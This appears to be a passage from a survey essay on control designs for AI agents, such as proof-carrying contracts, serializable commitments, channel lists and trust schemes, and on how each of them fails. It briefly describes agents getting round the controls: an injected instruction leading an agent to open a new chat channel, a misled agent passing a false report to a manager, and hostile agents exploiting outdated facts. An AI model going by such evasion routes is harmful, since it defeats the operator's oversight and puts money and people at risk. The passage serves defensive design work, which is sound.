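Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the protection holds at every moment from the start of the contract to its end, for every agent and every sequence of requests. The theorem has seven assumptions:

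- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The description of each tool covers everything that can happen while the tool runs.
- The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own automatic steps keep it in one.
- The Airlock runs as designed.
- Its records describe the world correctly.
- The written conditions express the protection that the parties want.
- The agent can act only through the Airlock.

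None of these assumptions depends on the agent's intentions, but other agents can make some of them false. Suppose the description of an email tool allows for new messages arriving but not for old ones disappearing. If another company's agent deletes a message, the description is wrong and the theorem no longer applies. A designer could allow for more outside interference, but this makes proofs harder. If the description allowed for outsiders breaking the contract at any moment, the Airlock could never approve anything.

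Ciliberto and colleagues' remedy is custody, meaning the protected resource accepts instructions only from the Airlock. Isolating the agent stops it from bypassing the Airlock, while custody stops everyone else. In the 2,000-euro example, the subscription agent with the account's password could overspend because the account was not in custody.

The parties can also write the wrong contract. For example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, allows a useless trip. If the agent runs on another company's language model, that company receives whatever the agent sends to the model, even if the Airlock checks every tool call.

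It is unknown how many tasks these limits would keep an agent from completing. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest measuring task completion together with violations, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything. Their theorem covers only one agent acting under one contract, and they leave the case of several agents with shared resources to a second paper.

### Serializable commitments

An agent may take seconds to decide, and other agents can change the facts in the meantime. For example, two purchasing agents that read the ledger at the same moment could together exceed the 2,000-euro limit. Databases prevent this with serializability, meaning the result is the same as if the transactions had run one after another. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) extends the idea to facts outside the database, such as whether a supplier's certificate is still valid or a manager has withdrawn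 approval.

In one design, trusted software records every fact it shows the agent. When the agent proposes an action, the software seals the proposal together with those facts and locks everything the action depends on. Outside parties, such as the issuer of a certificate, must promise to keep their facts unchanged until the action is complete. The software then compares the current facts with the recorded ones, carries out the action and writes a receipt.

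In strict mode, the software refuses the action if any recorded fact has changed. In compatible mode, it checks whether the action is still acceptable under all the current facts together. Suppose an agent wants to order 30 units when the company has 40 and may hold at most 100. The order is still acceptable if only the stock changes, rising to 60, or if only the limit changes, falling to 85. If both happen, the total would be 90, which is over the new limit, and checking each change separately would miss this.

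He and Yu prove that, even if the agent is hostile, the actions completed in strict mode fit some serial order and every fact the agent relied on was still true when its action took effect. But the proof assumes that the trusted software captures every relevant input, and that every program able to change the protected data uses the same locks. An unlisted agent that writes directly to the database can invalidate the guarantee.

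When nothing changed, the checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per action, a small delay compared with the 1.4 seconds or so that the simulated agents took to decide. When outside facts changed for 20% of actions, strict mode completed 80.1% of actions and compatible mode 92.8%. An uncertain outcome can be a greater burden, because an outside party has to keep its promise until it has proof of what happened, which could take indefinitely long.

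The security results are less convincing. He and Yu report that their prototype handled all 28 test cases as specified. But in one case they describe, compatible mode accepted an order for 60 units when 45 were already counted against a limit of 80. The total of 105 exceeds the limit, and the paper elsewhere calls this combination invalid. Either the description of the test is wrong or the software accepted an order it should have refused.

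### When the operator misses a channel

The main objection to all these designs is that they replace a list of agents with a list of channels, which can also be incomplete. He and Yu acknowledge that leaving out a relevant fact "is not guaranteed to fail closed". (They write elsewhere that uncaptured outside facts do fail closed, but this is possible only if the software knows that a fact is missing.)

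There is also a proof that better software can't solve this. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and harmful in another, and the two look identical to the software. Software that sometimes approves the action in the safe situation will sometimes approve it in the harmful one too. It can avoid every harmful approval only by always refusing in both.

For spending, the effect of a missing channel is easy to write down. Let c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>n</sub> be the daily limits on the channels that the operator knows about, and h the loss through any others. The total daily loss is at most

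c<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub> + h.

If an agent can spend $1,000 by card, $500 on refunds and $200 on gift vouchers, the known channels add up to $1,700. If it can also sign up for services that send an invoice later, the loss could be as large as the company's bank balance. A cap on all spending from the account also covers the invoices, because they are paid from that account.

Operators build or rent the channels their agents use and can inspect them. They can also start with an agent that has no connections and open one channel at a time. If they forget to open a channel, it stays closed, which makes the agent less useful but no less safe. If they instead start with an ordinary office computer and block the channels that seem dangerous, any channel they forget stays open. Operators can't start with no other agents in the world and let them in one at a time, because other agents already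 exist.

A list of channels is also usually much shorter than a list of agents. If an operator has a 1% chance of missing each item, independently, a list of 12 channels is complete 89% of the time, while a list of 1,000 agents is almost never complete.

The reply is weaker for rented channels. As Chen and colleagues note, many of the tools that agents use are separate services from independent authors, and a tool's description can change after someone has approved it. An agent may also open channels itself, as one did when planted instructions led it to set up a new chat connection. The operator has to prevent the agent from opening channels and recheck rented ones whenever they change.

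### Harm through people and markets

Limits on an agent don't apply to the people who read its messages. Suppose the purchasing agent can spend only $1,000 a day but can write to a manager who may approve $50,000. A dishonest seller's agent could give it a persuasive but false report. If the purchasing agent passes the report on in good faith, the manager could approve a large payment even though the agent stayed within all its limits.

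Here the operator can still protect the money by limiting the account or requiring a second person to approve large payments, because it controls the account. It has no such control over information, so once a manager has read a false report or a stranger has received a passport, no account-wide limit reduces the damage. The operator can only limit what the agent may send and to whom.

Limiting each agent is even harder to rely on in markets, because agents that stay within their limits can still raise prices together. Suppose 2,000 companies each have a purchasing agent that can spend $1,000 a day, and a forecast of a shortage leads every agent to spend the full amount on the same component. If the component's normal sales are $4 million a day, the extra $2 million raises demand by half, and the price may jump. A hospital that needs the component would then pay more, even though it has no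 AI agent and no company exceeded its limit.

No operator could find this problem by inspecting its own channels, because the harm comes from the total across all operators. An oracle that can only publish forecasts has the same problem, even though it has only one channel.

Inspecting channels works well for money, files and passwords that the operator controls, but poorly for effects that depend on what other people do next. Enforceable contracts could make some of those effects worse. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that reliable commitments can support harmful coordination or make threats more credible.

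### Restricting an agent or joining a trust scheme

Reid and colleagues discuss two settings for agents in open environments. The operator can strictly limit what its agent may do, or let a general-purpose agent take part in governance that several bodies share without a central authority. This governance could include registries, credentials and ways to settle disputes.

An operator can restrict an agent immediately, without anyone else's help. A $1,000 limit on a purchasing agent requires no registry and no agreement from sellers. But the agent will refuse to place a $5,000 order with an honest supplier of 20 years, just as it would with a stranger.

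A trust scheme makes that order possible, but it mostly limits the average loss. If one order in 1,000 from registered sellers is fraudulent and costs $500, the average loss is 50 cents per order. But if someone steals the registry's signing key, every new seller could be fake, and the average from past orders no longer predicts future losses.

The operator can combine the approaches by using the trust scheme to set the limits. Suppose the agent may spend $1,000 a day with unknown sellers and another $5,000 with registered ones. The supplier's order can now go through, and the company loses at most $6,000 a day even if every seller and the registry are dishonest.

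Of the two approaches, only shared arrangements can address harm that many agents cause together. A single company can't stop 2,000 purchasing agents from driving up a price, but an exchange they use could slow their orders. It would need to cover enough of the agents to limit the price rise, though not necessarily all of them.

The designs differ in what an operator has to list and in how much one mistake can cost:

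| Design | What the operator must list | What one omission can cost | What usefulness is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universally composable protocols | What the ideal process allows, and the set-up | The guarantee, if another protocol shares the set-up | Open-ended tasks, and some tasks without trusted set-up |
| Separating instructions from data | Untrusted sources, and rules for each tool | An attacker can give instructions through a source marked as trusted | About 7 percentage points of AgentDojo tasks for CaMeL |
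| Narrow permissions | Everything the agent can reach | Whatever the forgotten permission allows | Tasks that need a permission the agent lacks |
| Spending limits | Every way to spend | The whole balance, unless the account has its own limit | Orders above the limit |
| Circuit breakers | Warning signs, and everything that must stop | Losses continue until someone notices | Work that false alarms interrupt |
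| Failing closed | Every check that an action needs | The action goes ahead unchecked | Work that stops when a check is unavailable |
| Proof-carrying contracts | Tools, their possible effects and the contract's conditions | Up to the full harm that the contract should prevent | Unmeasured; includes safe actions that the agent can't prove safe |
| Serializable commitments | Every relevant fact, and every program that can change it | An action based on outdated facts | With 20% of actions affected by changes, about 20% of actions in strict mode and 7% in compatible mode |
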